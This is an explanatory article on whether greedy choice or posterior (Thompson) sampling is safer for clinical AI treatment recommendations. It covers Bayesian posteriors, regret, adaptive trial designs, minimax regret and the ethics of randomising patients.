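# Posterior sampling and greedy choice in clinical AI: which is safer, and when the model can be trusted

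## What does a clinical AI have to decide, and what does its posterior tell it?

A clinical AI that recommends treatments has to choose among options whose effects are uncertain. Under greedy choice, it recommends the treatment with the highest expected benefit on present evidence. Under posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, it draws at random one plausible account of how well the treatments work, with likelier accounts drawn more often, and recommends the treatment that would be best if that account were true. The idea dates from 1933 and comes from clinical trials with two treatments. According to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), academics largely ignored it for some eighty years, until interest surged in areas including internet advertising and product recommendation.

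Both rules use a posterior, which is the set of probabilities a model assigns to the possible effects of each treatment, given the data. Which rule is safer for patients depends on whether those probabilities can be trusted and on what "safe" means.

### The treatment decision

Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, sets out the decision under the name of the treatment problem. A patient arrives with known features x, such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. The clinician or the system picks a treatment t. An outcome y follows that nobody could have known in advance, and a utility U puts a number on how good or bad it is for this patient. To get the expected utility of a treatment, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability under that treatment, and add up:

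expected utility of t = Σ U(y) × P(y | do(t), x), summed over the outcomes y

The "do" means that the probability describes what would happen if someone gave this treatment to a patient with these features, which can differ from what happened to the patients who got it in the past. If people who go without statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) tend to be sicker to begin with, a plain comparison of medical records will make the drug look better than it is. A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance alone decides who gets the drug.

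For a statin, the utility has to weigh strokes and heart attacks avoided against muscle damage and diarrhoea. Patients differ in how much they mind the side effects, so the best decision may differ between two people with identical features. Guidelines mostly ignore these differences and recommend a statin above some cut-off of cardiovascular risk, such as 10%. Weisenthal objects that a single cut-off may not suit every age group or every patient's preferences.

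Some systems include the trade-off between efficacy and safety in their formula. Kanrar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials*, propose a method for assigning drug doses that scores each dose as w × efficacy + (1 − w) × safety, where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the trial team fixes beforehand. They note that an oncology team may accept considerable risk for a large benefit, while a dermatology team would want almost no adverse effects. Earlier studies can inform w, but a posterior alone can't determine it, because how much risk a given benefit justifies is a value judgement.

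### From prior to posterior

Besides the utility, the calculation needs probabilities, which have to come from data. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a non-binding draft from the American medicines regulator, defines the terms used to calculate them. The prior is the probability distribution over the model's unknown quantities before the study. The likelihood relates those quantities to the data. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, which summarises what is known after the data are observed.

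The simplest useful case is the Beta-Bernoulli model. Each patient either recovers or does not, and each treatment has a fixed but unknown recovery rate θ. Before seeing any data, we assume every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This flat prior is written Beta(1,1). Beta(α,β) is a probability distribution over the possible rates, with mean α/(α+β), and it gets narrower as α+β grows.

Suppose that 60 of 100 patients on treatment A recover and 40 do not. For a given θ, the probability of that record is proportional to θ^60 × (1−θ)^40. Multiplying by a flat prior doesn't change the curve's shape, so the posterior is Beta(61,41). As Russo and colleagues show, each recovery adds one to the first number and each failure adds one to the second. Only two patients have had treatment B, which is newer, and one of them recovered.

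| Treatment | Recovered / not | Posterior | Mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 / 40 | Beta(61,41) | 0.598 | 0.50 to 0.69 |
| B | 1 / 1 | Beta(2,2) | 0.500 | 0.09 to 0.91 |

A credible interval is a range that contains the true cure rate with the stated probability, according to the posterior. The two means differ by only 10 percentage points, but B's interval is much wider than A's. B has about a 10% chance of curing more than 80% of patients, and the same chance of curing fewer than 20%. For A, both probabilities are negligible.

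The choice of prior affects the posterior for B much more than the posterior for A. If we start instead from Beta(6,4), which assumes that most treatments for this disease work about 60% of the time, A's posterior becomes Beta(66,44), and its mean hardly changes, at 0.600. B's becomes Beta(7,5), with a mean of 0.583, which removes most of B's disadvantage without data from any new patients. Before trusting the posterior for a little-used treatment, one should therefore first ask where the prior came from.

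### Chance and ignorance

These numbers involve two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance variation between patients. Even if A's recovery rate were known to be exactly 0.6, nobody could say whether the next patient would recover. The second is uncertainty about the rate itself, which the width of the posterior measures. Machine learning researchers call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and medical decision analysts call them first-order and second-order uncertainty. *Optimal sequence of tests for the mediastinal staging*, a decision analysis of tests in lung cancer, gives an example. A doctor who knows that 5% of people have a disease still cannot tell whether a randomly chosen person has it. A doctor who does not know the prevalence either might describe it with a Beta(5,95) distribution.

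Data from more patients reduces ignorance about a treatment's recovery rate but doesn't remove the chance variation in individual outcomes. If another 100 patients take B and 50 of them recover, the posterior becomes Beta(52,52), and the credible interval narrows from 0.09–0.91 to 0.40–0.60. The mean, which is the next patient's predicted chance of recovery, is still 0.5. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) makes the same point with a coin, where the predicted chance of heads on the next toss is one half whether the coin is known to be fair or nothing is known about it. Because the predicted chance of recovery is an average over the posterior, a system that reports only that number doesn't show how uncertain the recovery rate is.

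Chance variation can shrink too, but this takes more measurements on each patient. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on the uncertainty of classifiers, adds that extra measurements typically increase ignorance, because the same data have to support a more detailed model. Suppose that half of A's 100 patients carried some genetic marker, and that 40 of the 50 carriers recovered against 20 of the 50 others. The posteriors are now Beta(41,11), with mean 0.79, and Beta(21,31), with mean 0.40. A carrier's outlook is now a good deal more predictable, but both curves are wider than the original curve for A because each rests on only 50 patients. Doctors gather extra measurements by ordering further tests, and *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) says that doubt about a diagnosis is expected to fall as they add more informative, and more expensive, ones.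 As Hüllermeier and Waegeman also say, what counts as pure chance therefore depends on the information available to the model.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman report a common Bayesian argument that the distinction need not affect the choice of treatment if the decision has to be made now and nothing else is possible. It does matter when the decision can wait, or when some action, such as giving B to a patient, would reduce the uncertainty.

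### Well specified and misspecified models

A posterior assigns probability only to the candidate explanations the modeller included. The model is well specified if one of those explanations is true and the prior gives it reasonable weight. It is misspecified if none is true or if the prior nearly rules out the true one.

In the Beta-Bernoulli model, the candidates are fixed recovery rates. Suppose we split A's 100 patients by date instead of by marker, and find that 40 of the first 50 recovered but only 20 of the last 50. This could happen if A is an antibiotic and resistance is spreading. No fixed rate describes this pattern, but the posterior is still Beta(61,41). It is centred near 0.6 with an interval that looks reasonable, and it gives almost no probability to the rate of 0.4 that seems to hold today. Leaving out the marker does less harm. As long as half of all patients carry it, 0.6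 is still the right rate for an untested patient, and a model without the marker can be well specified for that purpose. The model becomes wrong if the proportion of carriers changes.

The prior alone can cause the harm. If the modeller gives zero prior probability to B curing more than 40% of patients, the posterior probability stays at zero no matter how many patients recover, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood.

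The width of the posterior reflects uncertainty about which of the model's candidates is right, but not about whether any of them is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider this hard to avoid, because learning from data normally assumes that the model is valid. A narrow posterior is therefore poor evidence that the model is right.

### Fixed models, learning systems and old records

A posterior also has a history, and clinical systems differ in how they come by theirs and in what happens to it next.

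Many clinical AI systems give a one-off recommendation from a fixed model. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA described the AI devices it had cleared so far as typically "locked" before marketing. In December 2024, the trade news site Healthcare Dive used the same word for the devices then on sale, in a report on final FDA guidance about plans that allow certain later modifications. A patient's outcome doesn't affect a locked model's later recommendations unless somebody collects the outcomes and updates the model.

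Other systems update from patient to patient. They are usually described mathematically as contextual bandits. At each step, the system sees a patient's features, picks one treatment, and observes the outcome of that treatment but not what would have happened under the alternatives. "Bandit" is an old word for a slot machine, and the original problem concerns a gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes a contextual bandit in a trial for people with hypertension, where the treatment is an app notification meant to reduce the salt in their diet. The dose-finding method of Kanrar and colleagues is also a contextual bandit, and its treatment is a drug.

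Because such a system learns only about the treatments it gives, it may have reason to explore, which means giving a treatment partly to learn from the outcome something useful for later patients. With data from only two patients on B, one more result noticeably changes the posterior for B, whereas one more result on A barely changes the posterior for A.

In the remaining setting, the system uses old records to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing treatments based on patient features. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) reviews attempts to train systems for medical decisions by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to good results. Most of this work uses fixed records, because unsafe exploration on patients is unacceptable. The best-known examples use intensive-care data to learn how to give fluids and blood-pressure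 drugs in sepsis. Clinicians chose those treatments for reasons that the records only partly capture, and the sickest patients got different care. Having more records does not solve this problem, because, as Zhao notes, millions of them can hold almost no evidence about a rare treatment for a rare kind of patient. The system also cannot try other treatments, since the outcomes it learns from have already happened.

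Conclusions from one setting do not always apply to another. The case for exploration assumes that someone will use what is learned, which is true of the hypertension app but may not be true of a locked device. The stakes also differ. Zhao thinks a low-risk message can support cautious learning during use, whereas a drug or device may need prior evidence and close oversight.

### Three kinds of safety

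"Safe" can mean safe for the current patient or for all future patients, and safe on average or in the worst case. The discussion below separates three meanings.

Expected loss to the present patient is the expected utility the patient gives up by receiving one treatment when another has a higher expected utility. If a recovery scores 1 and a failure scores 0, then on the posteriors above, a patient who gets B instead of A loses 0.598 − 0.5 = 0.098, or about a tenth of a recovery. The system can compute this figure before it acts, but the figure will be wrong if the posterior is wrong.

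Risk of severe harm is the probability that the patient dies or suffers some other grave injury from the treatment. Expected utility includes such events, but a higher cure rate can outweigh them. Imagine a treatment C that cures 65% of patients and kills one in 500. If death is scored at −10, C's expected utility is 0.65 − 0.02 = 0.63, which is higher than A's. If death is scored at −30, C's expected utility is 0.59, which is slightly lower than A's. The choice depends on a score that somebody had to make up. This is why Zhao argues against expressing firm clinical exclusions only as large penalties, and warns that a limit on expected harm may not be enough when a rare violation is severe. Data also help least with this risk. If C kills one patient in 500, a trial of 100 patients will have no deaths about 82% of the time.

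Long-run loss concerns everyone the system treats. Researchers usually measure it by regret, the total expected benefit lost compared with always giving the best treatment. Suppose A's true recovery rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.7. Each patient who gets A adds 0.1 to the regret, so a thousand of them add up to 100 lost recoveries on average. If the system keeps giving A forever, the regret is linear, which means it grows in proportion to the number of patients and the average loss per patient never vanishes. Researchers can calculate regret exactly in a simulation, where they know the true rates, but can only estimate it in a hospital. In this example the posterior had A ahead by 0.098 although B was better by 0.1, which is not unusual with only two patients on B.

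## How do greedy choice and posterior sampling pick the next treatment?

Greedy choice and posterior sampling use the same posterior and utility. Greedy choice averages over all the plausible treatment effects, while posterior sampling uses a single random draw.

### Greedy choice

For each patient, a greedy system takes these steps:

1. For each treatment, compute the patient's expected utility under every candidate set of treatment effects, and average the results, weighting each candidate by its posterior probability.
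2. Recommend the treatment with the highest average.
3. If the outcome becomes known, update the posterior before the next patient arrives.

When a recovery scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the averages are the posterior means, which were 0.598 for A and 0.5 for B. The system therefore recommends A to every similar patient until new outcomes put B's mean above A's. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms*, call this rule "current belief" and describe it as myopic because it aims only at the best immediate result.

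A common shortcut, the plug-in version of greedy choice, leaves out the averaging. The system fits a single model to the data and recommends whatever is best under that model, as if the model were certainly true. Russo and colleagues describe this version in their tutorial, using the posterior mean as the fitted value. For a treatment that either works or doesn't, this gives the same answer as the full average, because the expected chance of recovery is the posterior mean.

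The plug-in and averaging versions of greedy choice can give different results when the fitted value is not the posterior mean. Suppose 20 patients have taken a treatment D and none has died. The death rate that best fits these data is zero, so a plug-in system that uses this rate subtracts nothing for the risk of death. With a flat prior, the posterior for the death rate is Beta(1,21), which has a mean of 1/22, or about 4.5%. If a death scores −10, full averaging subtracts about 0.45 from D's expected utility. A prior based on similar drugs would probably lower the 4.5% a lot, but not to zero. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, describe treating an estimate as the truth as a form of overfitting, meaning that the system draws stronger conclusions than its data support. From here on, "greedy choice" means the version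 that averages.

### Posterior sampling

Thompson sampling is named after William Thompson, whose paper *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (1933) considered two treatments and the probability P, given the data so far, that the first is better than the second. He suggested that the fraction of patients who get the first treatment should rise with P, in a passage quoted by *The Bayesian Design of Adaptive Clinical Trials*. The simplest way is to give the first treatment to a fraction P of patients and the second to the rest. As Ortega and Braun explain, this avoids permanently withholding a treatment that is better but has done badly so far by chance. Meanwhile, only the smaller share of patients gets the treatment that seems worse.

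The modern version usually handles one patient at a time and never has to compute P:

1. Draw one complete set of treatment effects at random from the posterior.
2. Compute the patient's expected utility under each treatment as if the drawn effects were true.
3. Recommend the treatment with the highest result.
4. Observe the outcome, update the posterior, and make a fresh draw for the next patient.

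For one patient, the recovery rates drawn might be 0.63 for A and 0.41 for B, so the patient gets A. For the next, they might be 0.57 for A and 0.72 for B, so that patient gets B. B's draws vary far more than A's because its posterior is much wider.

The system has to make only one draw per patient, because averaging thousands of draws would give back the posterior means, and it would always recommend A, as greedy choice does. It also has to draw the effects of all treatments together. If A and B are drugs of the same class, for example, good results for one may be evidence for the other, and separate draws would ignore that connection.

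Only the outcome in step 4 changes the posterior. The fact that a patient got B is no evidence that B works. Ortega and Braun point out that a system can't learn anything about its environment from its own past choices, because it made them itself.

### Why the draw matches the probability of being best

Posterior sampling recommends each treatment with a probability equal to the posterior probability that it is the best one. For example, if the posterior consists of 1,000 equally likely hypotheses about the recovery rates of A and B, and B is the better treatment in 356 of them, then the posterior probability that B is better is 35.6%. Posterior sampling picks one of the 1,000 hypotheses at random and recommends the treatment that is better under it, so it recommends B with probability 35.6%.

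The general argument is just as short. Write θ for the true effects and θ* for the draw. Given the data, the system's uncertainty about θ is described by the posterior, and θ* comes from that same posterior. Whatever is true of one with a certain probability is therefore true of the other with the same probability:

P(system picks k | data) = P(k is best under θ* | data) = P(k is best under θ | data)

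This is known as probability matching. The probabilities come from the model, so if the model is misspecified, posterior sampling still matches them, but they may have little to do with which treatment is really better.

For A and B we can work out the figure by hand. B's posterior is Beta(2,2), under which the probability that B's rate is below some value x is 3x² − 2x³. Averaging this over the posterior for A's rate θ, which is Beta(61,41), gives the probability that B is worse:

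- the average of θ² is (61 × 62) / (102 × 103) = 0.3600
- the average of θ³ is 0.3600 × 63/104 = 0.2181
- P(B is worse) = 3 × 0.3600 − 2 × 0.2181 = 0.644
- P(B is better) = 1 − 0.644 = 0.356

If the posterior stays as it is, posterior sampling gives B to about 36 in 100 such patients, and greedy choice gives it to none. The patients who get B have a somewhat worse expected outcome than they would on A. The share who get B depends heavily on the prior. With the Beta(6,4) prior from earlier, the probability that B is better rises to 0.47, but greedy choice still gives everyone A.

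The posterior changes with each outcome. If the next patient takes B, the probability that B is better rises from 0.36 to 0.53 if they recover and drops to 0.19 if they don't. If the next patient takes A instead, the probability stays within 0.01 of 0.36 whether or not they recover. If another 100 patients take B and only 50 recover, the probability falls to about 0.08, and posterior sampling will have mostly stopped giving B by then.

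Greedy choice picks the treatment with the highest mean recovery rate, which may not be the treatment most likely to be best. Suppose two more patients recover, one on each treatment. A's mean is now 0.602 and B's is 0.600, so a greedy system still recommends A. But the probability that B is better is 52%, because B's posterior, Beta(3,2), has a long tail of low recovery rates that pulls down its mean.

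Posterior sampling takes into account how sure we are about a treatment as well as its average success rate. Russo and colleagues give an example with three options. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. The second and third have similar means, but posterior sampling picks the second almost never and the third about 18% of the time. This is because the third could still be the best after only five attempts, while 1,000 attempts leave practically no chance that the second is.

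### Other kinds of random choice

Psychologists also use the term "probability matching" for the tendency of people and animals to predict an uncertain event about as often as it happens. If an event is known to happen 60% of the time, this is a mistake, because predicting it 60% of the time is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, whereas always predicting it is right 60% of the time. Ortega and Braun note that Thompson's problem is different because the probabilities of success are unknown. Posterior sampling matches the probability that a treatment is best, which moves towards 0 or 1 as evidence accumulates.

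Russo and colleagues warn against a related misreading, in which the system draws an outcome for each treatment instead of a recovery rate. Such a system would simulate one patient on A and one on B, recommend the treatment whose patient recovers, and toss a coin if both or neither do. Suppose the recovery rates are known to be exactly 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. B wins outright with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and it also wins half of the ties, which occur with probability 0.5, so B gets 45% of patients. More data would never reduce this share, because the randomness comes from chance variation between patients. Posterior sampling would give everyone A here, because it averages over that variation in step 2, as greedy choice does, and randomises only over what is still unknown about the treatments.

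Sampling a language model's reply about which treatment to use isn't posterior sampling, because it draws an answer rather than a hypothesis about treatment effects. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next fragment of text from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If a chatbot recommends A in 70 of 100 replies, this doesn't mean there is a 70% probability that A is better. The proportion also depends on the temperature and the wording of the question, neither of which is evidence about the treatments. Setting the temperature to zero, which engineers call greedy decoding, isn't greedy choice in the sense used here. It makes the model choose the most likely next fragment each time, which may not lead to the treatment with the highest expected utility.

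### Versions used in clinical trials

Response-adaptive randomisation shifts the odds of assignment towards treatments that are doing better. Thall and Wathen (2007), in *Practical Bayesian Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials*, start from the problem that randomising patients can conflict with what physicians feel is good practice, for example when a physician already favours one treatment. Trial statisticians usually compute each treatment's probability of being best and randomise with those probabilities, which is Thompson's original form of posterior sampling. The *Protocol for an automated, pragmatic, embedded, adaptive randomised controlled trial* describes a study of phone reminders for clinic attendance in Botswana that does this every 24 hours. A computer estimates the probabilities from many posterior draws and uses them to set the next day's allocation.

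Trials often adjust the probabilities before using them to assign treatments. Wathen and Thall (2017), in *A simulation study of outcome adaptive randomization in multi-arm clinical trials*, explain that the unadjusted rule has a problem called "stickiness". If a worse treatment happens to do well early on, it is likely to get a larger share of later patients, which makes the trial less likely to identify the better one.

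One remedy is tempering, which raises the probabilities to a power c and rescales them so that they add up to 1. If r_k is the posterior probability that treatment k is best, then:

share of patients for k = r_k^c / (r_1^c + r_2^c + … + r_K^c)

With c = 0, every treatment gets an equal share, as in ordinary equal randomisation. With c = 1, the result is Thompson's rule. Wathen and Thall describe c = 0.5 as very common. Another choice is c = t/2n, where t is the number of patients so far and n is the planned total, so c grows from almost 0 to 0.5 during the trial. According to Chen and colleagues, biostatisticians commonly use this version, while machine learning researchers mostly keep c = 1. *Quantifying Efficiency Gains of Innovative Designs of Two-Arm Vaccine Trials for COVID-19* also uses an exponent that grows during the trial, to slow the move towards probabilities of 0 and 1.

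Another remedy, clipping, sets a floor and a ceiling, such as 10% and 90%, and moves any probability outside this range to the nearest limit. The table shows how many patients in 100 would get B under each version, first with the posterior from the example and then in a case where B has a 2% chance of being better.

| Version | B better with probability 0.356 | B better with probability 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
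| Equal randomisation (c = 0) | 50 | 50 |
| c = t/2n, halfway through the trial (c = 0.25) | 46 | 27 |
| c = 0.5 | 43 | 12.5 |
| Thompson's rule (c = 1) | 36 | 2 |
| Thompson's rule, clipped to 10–90% | 36 | 10 |

Tempering makes the treatments' shares of patients more equal at every stage of the trial, while clipping changes nothing until one treatment is far ahead. With more than two treatments, clipping can also fail to guarantee the minimum share, because Wathen and Thall's version rescales the clipped probabilities to add up to 1. If one of five treatments has a 96% probability of being best and the other four have 1% each, clipping gives 90% for the first and 10% for each of the others, or 130% in total. After rescaling, the first treatment gets 69% of patients and the others get just under 8% each, which is below the 10% minimum.

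Many designs also begin with a burn-in, a period before any adaptation starts. Wathen and Thall's simulated five-arm trials all randomise the first 50 patients equally, ten to each treatment. *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials* (Granholm, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) combines all of these measures in a worked example about three drugs for a heart rhythm disorder in intensive care. The design splits patients equally among the drugs until outcomes are available for 500 patients. It then tempers the probabilities with c = 0.5 and guarantees each drug at least 25% of patients, so no drug can get more than half while all three remain in the trial.

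Because of these choices, "Thompson sampling" can mean different designs in medicine. *A historical note* (Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) discusses an influential 2011 criticism of response-adaptive randomisation. In the 2011 simulations, the phase II trials used tempering without a burn-in, and the phase III trials used a burn-in and clipping without tempering. A result for one of these designs may not hold for the other, or for plain Thompson sampling.

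### Other rules

Other rules address the same problem. Epsilon-greedy usually makes the greedy choice but, with a small probability ε, picks a treatment completely at random, even one that the data have almost ruled out. Upper confidence bound methods add a bonus to each treatment's estimated benefit, with larger bonuses for treatments with less data, and pick the treatment with the highest total. The Gittins index also gives each treatment a score that includes the value of learning about it. Always picking the treatment with the highest score is optimal in the standard bandit problem if the prior is right and later patients count for steadily less.

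Chen and colleagues use a version of the Gittins index that gives an untried treatment with a flat prior a score of 0.87, although its expected recovery rate is 0.5. In most other problems, finding the best long-run policy means planning through every possible sequence of treatments and outcomes. Ortega and Braun note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. With two treatments and two possible outcomes, 20 patients give about a trillion possible sequences.

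## For a single patient, which choice is safer?

When a system recommends a treatment for one patient and nobody will use the outcome to treat anyone else, greedy choice gives that patient the highest expected utility if the posterior is right. Randomising can at best do equally well. This is roughly the situation with a locked device whose results nobody collects.

### The proof and the cost

Write m_k for the patient's expected utility under treatment k, averaged over the posterior, and m_max for the largest of these. A rule that randomises picks treatment k with some probability p_k. The random draw adds no information about the patient or the treatments to what is already in the posterior, so the patient's expected utility is a weighted average of the m_k:

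p_1 × m_1 + p_2 × m_2 + … + p_K × m_K ≤ m_max

The expected benefit of choosing a treatment at random is a weighted average of the treatments' expected benefits, so it can't exceed the highest of them. It equals the highest only if the random choice selects only among treatments tied for best. Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, applies the same reasoning to the last patient in a sequence, who should get the treatment with the higher posterior mean because no later patients can benefit from what is learned.

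In the example with treatments A and B, posterior sampling gives B with probability 0.356, and a patient's expected chance of recovery is 0.098 lower with B than with A. The expected loss is therefore 0.356 × 0.098 = 0.035 recoveries per patient, or about 3.5 recoveries if 100 patients arrive before any of their outcomes are known. Tossing a fair coin for each patient would lose 4.9, and greedy choice would lose none.

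One might object that B could really be the better treatment, in which case the patients who get it gain. The gap of 0.098 already takes this into account. When B is better, its recovery rate is higher by 15 percentage points on average, but when it is worse, it is worse by about 24 points, and it is more likely to be worse:

0.356 × 0.150 − 0.644 × 0.235 = −0.098

The loss from posterior sampling is often smaller than this. With the Beta(6,4) prior, it gives B to 47 patients in 100, but the two means are so close that the loss is less than one recovery. The loss is larger when a treatment has a fair chance of being slightly better and some chance of being much worse.

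### Severe harm

Treatment D from the previous section, with no deaths in 20 patients but a posterior mean death rate of 4.5%, is such a case. Suppose we know that D cures 75% of patients, that A cures 60%, and that A never kills anyone. If a death scores −10, D is better than A only if its death rate is below 1.5%, which has a posterior probability of 27%. Posterior sampling therefore gives D to 27 patients in 100, of whom 1.2 would die on average, while greedy choice gives it to nobody. Posterior sampling chooses D as often as D is likely to be better, regardless of how much worse it might be. These numbers are only illustrative, because they rest on a flat prior.

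Greedy choice doesn't minimise deaths either. If a death is scored as −10, it picks the earlier treatment C over A, even though C kills some patients. It maximises whatever utility the designers chose, so it can be dangerous if they leave out a harm.

Manski (2018), in *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty*, analyses the choice between surveillance, meaning regular check-ups, and aggressive treatment for someone at risk of a disease. Take a preventive operation for a disease that is painful but not dangerous. Staying well scores 1, having the disease scores 0, and having the milder form that occurs after an operation scores 0.8. The operation also disables one patient in 100, which we score as a loss of 20, so its expected cost is 0.2. For a patient with a 10% chance of the disease, the two ways of scoring give:

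| Option | Disability left out | Disability included |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Operation | 0.98 | 0.78 |

A greedy system recommends the operation in one case and surveillance in the other. Manski derives a general threshold for this kind of problem. The operation is worthwhile only if the probability of disease exceeds

p* = loss if the patient would have stayed well / (that loss + gain if the patient would have fallen ill)

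which here is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. If the designers leave out the disability, the threshold falls to zero and the system recommends surgery to everyone with any risk at all. Posterior sampling would make the same mistake, because it uses the same utility with the drawn effects.

### When nobody has credible probabilities

The proof also requires a posterior that someone has good reason to believe. Manski, an economist, thinks clinicians often lack one. The only credible estimate of a treatment's chance of curing a patient may be a range, such as 20 to 40%. A Bayesian has to spread probability over that range, and how they spread it can determine which treatment they choose. Manski cites a warning from the Bayesian statistician James Berger that an inappropriate prior can make a formally rational analysis terrible in practice.

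More data don't always narrow the range of possible recovery rates. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives a formula for what records of past treatment show without further assumptions. Suppose a hospital has a million records. In 60% of them the patient got A, and 60% of those patients recovered. The others got B, and half of them recovered. Nobody knows how the B patients would have done on A; all of them might have recovered, or none. If everyone had taken A, the recovery rate could have been anything from 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to 0.36 + 0.40 = 0.76. For B, the range is 0.20 to 0.80. Another million records like these would leave both ranges as wide as before. A posterior would still assign probabilities within them, but those probabilities would come from the modeller's assumptions about how doctors chose treatments.

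For such cases, Manski favours a criterion called minimax regret. It requires a list of the possible states of the world but no probabilities for them. The regret of a single decision in a given state is how much it loses compared with the best decision in that state. The criterion picks the decision whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Manski's two-state example, from *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* (2005), is an imaginary epidemic called x-pox. Everyone has the disease, and there are two treatments, a and b. One saves everyone who takes it and the other saves nobody. Experts agree that there is a 0.7 probability that b is the one that works. Suppose everyone needs treatment before any outcomes are known.

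| Rule | Share given b | Survivors if a works | Survivors if b works | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 100% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Posterior sampling | 70% | 30% | 70% | 58% |
| Minimax regret | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In either state, the best decision would save everyone, so giving everyone b could have a regret of 100 percentage points. An even split has a regret of 50 points whichever treatment works, and any other split has a higher regret in one of the two states.

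For an individual patient, greedy choice is the best of these rules, since it offers a 70% chance of survival. Manski notes that people choosing for themselves would all take b. Unlike an individual, a society can spread the risk by splitting people between treatments, and the argument for doing so here is that giving everyone b has a 30% chance of killing them all. Whether this justifies a lower expected number of survivors depends on how one values the outcomes. A Bayesian planner who cares only about the expected number gives everyone b. If the planner instead values the logarithm of the survival rate, which makes total extinction infinitely bad, the best choice is to give b to 70% of people. Posterior sampling gives b to the same share, but this match depends on the logarithm and on the all-or-nothing outcomes.

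Manski's division of patients differs from posterior sampling in what determines the shares. If the probability that b works rose to 99%, posterior sampling would give b to 99% of patients, but minimax regret would still give it to half, because it ignores the probabilities and looks only at how large the losses could be. In the hospital example, giving everyone A could lose up to 0.80 − 0.36 = 0.44, and giving everyone B could lose up to 0.76 − 0.20 = 0.56. The minimax-regret share for B is then

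0.44 / (0.44 + 0.56) = 44%

Manski also fixes the shares in advance, while posterior sampling leaves the exact split to chance. He would revise the shares as new outcomes narrow the ranges, so the division also has some value for later patients.

When a clinician must choose one treatment for one patient, minimax regret gives a definite answer. Suppose the probability of disease in the surgery example is between 5% and 40%. At 40%, surveillance scores 0.60 and the operation 0.72, so choosing surveillance could lose up to 0.12. At 5%, the scores are 0.95 and 0.79, so choosing the operation could lose up to 0.16. Surveillance has the smaller maximum loss, so under this rule the clinician should choose it. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) sets out a similar comparison, in which the clinician acts as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, here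 22.5%. A clinician who cared only about the worst outcome would act as if it were 40% and operate.

The answer changes if the clinician may toss a weighted coin. According to *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), minimax regret then always requires randomising between two treatments when either might be better, because expected regret is calculated before the toss. After the toss, the patient receives one treatment and is no better protected than if the doctor had simply chosen it.

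Minimax regret can put half of all patients on a treatment that almost certainly doesn't work, as in the 99% case. It also doesn't protect against every wrong model, because somebody has to list the possible states, and Manski acknowledges that decision theory makes no allowance for states missing from the list. He claims only that minimax regret is reasonable, since no choice is best in every state.

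Treating similar patients differently may also conflict with a legal or moral principle of equal treatment. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) shows how to calculate the increase in the largest possible loss from obeying that principle. In the hospital example, dividing the patients between treatments limits this loss to 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.25 per patient. If everyone must get the same treatment, the lowest limit the planner can achieve is 0.44.

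### Is it wrong to give a treatment that looks worse?

Even a small expected loss may wrong the patient who bears it. London (2017), in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, reconstructs this objection from critics of adaptive trials and then answers it. The critics argue that if an informed doctor judges treatment A 70% likely to be better for you than B, the doctor should give you A. Giving you B is not acceptable to them even if the randomisation made A more likely. One of the critics, Saxman, adds that patients who enter an adaptive trial early bear more of the risk than those who enter later.

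The reply is that ordinary trials do worse for their patients. Thompson wanted to expose as few people as possible to the inferior drug while finding out which one it was. Berry, a biostatistician at MD Anderson Cancer Center, recalls being surprised that trialists kept randomising patients to treatments that were doing poorly, and avoided the ethical dilemma by not looking at the results. He calls this blinding unethical in itself. With two treatments, flat priors and immediate outcomes, equal randomisation cures 50% of patients on average, while the best adaptive strategy cures 64.9% of the first 100.

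Berry's figures are a good argument for using results as they come in, but not specifically for posterior sampling, because his best strategy picks one treatment for each patient and has reason to randomise only when the treatments are tied, for example before any data exist. Researchers also dispute whether adaptive randomisation spares patients overall. Hey and Kimmelman (2015), in *Are Outcome-Adaptive Allocation Trials Ethical?*, describe equal allocation as the most efficient scheme, and London reports an apparent consensus that equal allocation is more efficient when there are only two treatments. A less efficient trial may need more patients to reach an answer.

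Much of the argument depends on equipoise, the uncertainty that is supposed to make randomisation acceptable. The legal scholar Charles Fried took this to mean the individual investigator's own uncertainty. On that view, a posterior that favours A has already ended equipoise. Benjamin Freedman argued that honest disagreement among expert clinicians is enough, even if each of them is sure. London builds on Freedman, arguing that if some group of informed experts would recommend B for this patient, a doctor may give B, and so a trial may assign it by chance.

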